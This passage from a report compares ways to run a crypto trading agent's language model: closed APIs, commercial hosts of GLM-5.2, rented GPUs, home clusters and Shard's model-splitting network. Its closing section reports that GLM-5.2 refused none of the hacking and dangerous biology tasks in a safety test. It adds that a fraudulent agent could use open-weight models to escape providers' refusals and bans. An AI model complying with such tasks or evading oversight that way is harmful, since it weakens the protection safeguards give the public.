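The open-weight model costs less than a sixth as much, but the closed model in this comparison is one of the most expensive. The table adds two cheaper closed models, using autumn prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's price list, and the cost of renting eight GPUs.

| Option | Price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 per million tokens | $1,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 per million tokens | $450 |
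| GLM-5.2 from Phala | $1.40 / $4.40 per million tokens | $276 |
| GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model | $0.10 / $0.50 per million tokens | $22.50 |
| GLM-5.2 on eight rented GPUs | $2.59 per GPU per hour | $14,918 |

Caching can narrow the cost difference between closed and open models. If 4,000 of the 5,000 input tokens are fixed instructions, Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal Sonnet 5.5 price to reread them. With calls about 86 seconds apart, the cached text should stay available, and Sonnet's monthly bill falls to about $234. That is less than GLM-5.2 costs at Phala's full price, although some hosts of open-weight models may offer similar discounts.

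Renting GPUs costs so much because the operator pays for them even when the agent is idle. GLM-5.2 is also too large for one GPU. vLLM is a popular program for serving models, and its setup guide, *zai-org/GLM-5.2*, uses eight GPUs by default. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2* guide includes a four-GPU setup, which needs a more compressed version of the model. Renting four GPUs at Vultr's price would still cost about $7,460 a month.

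One agent would barely use that hardware. In tests of coding agents, SemiAnalysis' *GPU rankings* measured 10,382 tokens per second on each GPU of the type Vultr rents for $2.59 an hour. At that rate, eight of them could process the agent's 5.5 million daily tokens in about 66 seconds. The trading agent would use the GPUs less efficiently because it sends one request at a time, while the tests ran many at once.

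A commercial host fills the idle time with other customers' requests. An operator running its own model can fill it only by running many agents. In vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), 24 GPUs handled roughly 700 requests at once with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. At these prices, renting eight GPUs becomes cheaper than Phala at 55 agents like this one, and cheaper than Fable 5.2 at nine. DX Research Group's agents together made about 357,000 calls a day, as many as 357 of these agents would make, so running its own model could well have saved money.

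### Commercial hosts and rented GPUs

A commercial host can cut off an agent in all the ways Anthropic or OpenAI can. But several companies host GLM-5.2, so the operator can switch to another and keep the same model. Prompts should need little or no rewriting. A few tests are still worthwhile, because hosts may compress the parameters differently to save memory.

Phala also tries to keep customers' prompts private by running GLM-5.2 in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware designed to stop the machine's owner from reading its contents. The hardware can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, as evidence that the protection is on. If the protection works as intended, Phala can't easily recognise a crypto agent from its prompts, but it still knows which account sent them and can close that account.

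With rented GPUs, nobody outside the operator's team approves individual requests. The cloud company can still shut down the servers, for instance if the operator doesn't pay or breaks the company's rules. The operator then has to find other GPUs and copy the model to them. At one byte per parameter, GLM-5.2 takes up about 744 GB, which would take around an hour and 40 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second. Finding eight free GPUs at short notice might take longer.

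A government could also order the hosts and cloud companies in its territory to stop serving a particular model. That would be harder to enforce than the June order against Fable 5, which only one company had to follow. Hosts in other countries could keep serving the model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware could still run it.

### A model on the operator's own machine

Running GLM-5.2 at home is barely possible. *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, describes running the model on four linked desktop computers, with about 15% of it removed to make it fit. The cluster processed prompts at about 500 tokens per second and generated answers at about 22.

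That speed is slow for a person waiting for a reply but fast enough for the example agent. Reading 5,000 tokens takes 10 seconds and writing 500 takes another 23, so the agent's 1,000 daily calls take about nine hours. If each computer cost $4,000, the cluster would cost as much as 58 months of GLM-5.2 from Phala, before electricity. The poster had tried only a few prompts and didn't know how well the cut-down model worked on real tasks.

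The hardware is improving. NVIDIA, which sells these desktops, now supports clusters of up to eight of them, according to NVIDIA employee Delgado (2026) in *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access to Open Source*.

ElizaOS's instructions for local models use a model that is cheaper to run, Eliza-1-9b, from the project's own Eliza-1 family. Judging by its name, it has about 9 billion parameters, roughly an eightieth as many as GLM-5.2. The version in the instructions stores them at about four bits each, so the file should be around 5 GB, small enough for many laptops.

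The operator can run Eliza-1 through Ollama. The other option, Local AI, reads model files directly from a folder, without a separate server program. Many of the other backends turn on automatically when the app starts, but the operator has to enable Local AI, according to elizaOS. An agent therefore can't fall back on it unless the operator has already set it up.

The instructions show that Eliza-1 can run locally, but they include no test scores. No public evidence shows how well it trades or how many agents use it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer GPU match the best models of a year earlier. If that still holds, a good small model could now do roughly what the best closed models did in late 2025. However, the finding applies to the best small models, and Eliza-1 may not be one of them.

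A small model can be useful even if it trades poorly. An operator could put Eliza-1 last in the fallback list and use it for a narrower task, such as answering customers while ordinary code closes the agent's positions. Even with a local model, the agent would need an internet connection to reach the blockchain.

### Splitting one model across many owners' GPUs

The fourth option is a network in which no single company owns the machines. In some of these networks, each GPU owner runs a whole model. On Swan Inference, for example, an owner might offer a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. GLM-5.2 is too large for one owner to run this way, so several owners have to share the work.

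*Shard*, by a developer called leyten, describes software that splits a language model across GPUs in different places. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the previous layer's output. GLM-5.2 has 78 layers, and Shard puts 13 on each of six GPUs. In a June 2026 test, those six GPUs and a seventh that coordinated them were spread across six US states and communicated over the public internet.

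The simplest way to produce an answer is to generate one token at a time, which is slow. The first GPU runs layers 1 to 13 and sends its results, a large set of numbers called activations, to the second GPU, which runs layers 14 to 26 and passes its own results on. The token is complete when the sixth GPU finishes, and the data must cross the country again for the next one. In this mode, leyten measured 1.87 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take about four and a half minutes.

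Shard speeds this up by having a much smaller model on the coordinator guess ahead. Suppose the small model proposes "Buy ether because fees are low". The six GPUs check all of those words in one trip. If only the last word differs from GLM-5.2's output, the coordinator keeps the first five and continues from there. The answer is the same as GLM-5.2 would have written on its own, but producing it takes fewer trips.

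Further changes provided most of the speed. Shard sends new guesses before the earlier ones have come back. This and a shorter return route raised the rate to 16.6 tokens per second, and a faster version of the small model raised it to about 30. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes about 17 seconds, plus the time to read the prompt. That would be fast enough for an agent that makes a decision every five minutes.

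These are leyten's own measurements, but leyten published a receipt for the run, which is better evidence than an announcement. The receipt lists the GPUs' identities, their internet addresses, the delays between them and a fingerprint of the output. A commercial host is still much faster. Baseten's *How we built the world’s fastest API for GLM-5.2* reports more than 280 tokens per second, as measured by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

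Virtuals adopted Shard in June 2026, but that doesn't show its agents were using it, and there is no public count of Virtuals agents that have sent requests through it. At the time, leyten's plan still listed basic features as future work, including letting anyone join with one command, paying GPU owners and handling machine failures. The machines also authenticated each other with a shared secret, so whoever gave out the secret decided who could join.

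Without the planned protection against failures, the model stops if any one machine fails. If each of the seven were online 99% of the time and they failed independently, all seven would be working only about 93% of the time, leaving the agent without its model for more than an hour and a half on an average day. Any GPU owner could also stop the model by unplugging a machine, at least until someone replaced that machine.

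Shard also has a privacy weakness. No machine holds the whole model, and data is encrypted between machines, but each GPU has to decrypt the data to work on it. A malicious GPU owner could therefore recover some of the user's text from the activations. leyten calls this the project's most important unsolved problem. For a trading agent, the leaked text could include a planned trade.

The operator also has to trust that strangers ran the right model. A dishonest GPU owner could save money by running a smaller model, or change an answer so that the agent buys a crypto token the owner holds. Delphi Digital, a crypto research firm, compares several ways to check. A full cryptographic proof takes about 150 seconds per output token for a Llama 3 model, so proving a 500-token answer would take almost 21 hours. A much faster method requires the GPU owner to put up a deposit and lets others challenge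 the answer, but a trade may go through before the challenge period ends. Another makes the calculation exactly repeatable so that a second machine can check it, and adds less than 2% to the work.

A decentralized hosting network can also have gatekeepers. Swan Inference tests each new machine, takes up to a day to approve it, and requires collateral before its owner can earn money. These steps probably improve reliability, but they also give someone the power to reject a machine.

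### The case for decentralized AI

Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June gave supporters of decentralized AI a strong example. If an open-weight model ran on many people's machines, no single company could be ordered to withdraw it. leyten's design goals include having no central server and no content filter. *An Open, Decentralized, and Scalable Framework for Large Language Model Inference* (Li, Jiang and Xu, 2026) argues that relying on central operators limits openness and concentrates ownership.

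Many supporters also have money at stake. Tokens linked to decentralized AI projects rose in price in June, so people who already held them gained even if no agent switched models. The price rises reflect what traders expected or hoped for and aren't evidence that operators moved their agents to these networks.

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model as quickly as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, mostly because the model's parameters are published. An agent using an open-weight model from an ordinary commercial host would also have kept running in June. A decentralized network adds protection mainly if every suitable host refuses the same customer, or if governments force them to. Neither is known to have happened to a crypto agent.

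The lack of a central provider also makes misuse harder to prevent. In a test by the safety nonprofit SaferAI, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't make them keep any safeguards. A fraudulent agent like the one Marino and Juels imagine could therefore use an open-weight model to avoid both a provider's refusals and its bans.

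Decentralized networks still depend on companies in other ways. Operators download the model and software from websites that can remove the files. A customer who pays in USDC relies on its issuer, and one who pays by card relies on a bank. The networks also need hardware, and leyten's test used NVIDIA GPUs. Better models currently come from a few companies that could stop publishing their parameters. An agent could keep using its old model, but that model would fall further behind newer ones each month.
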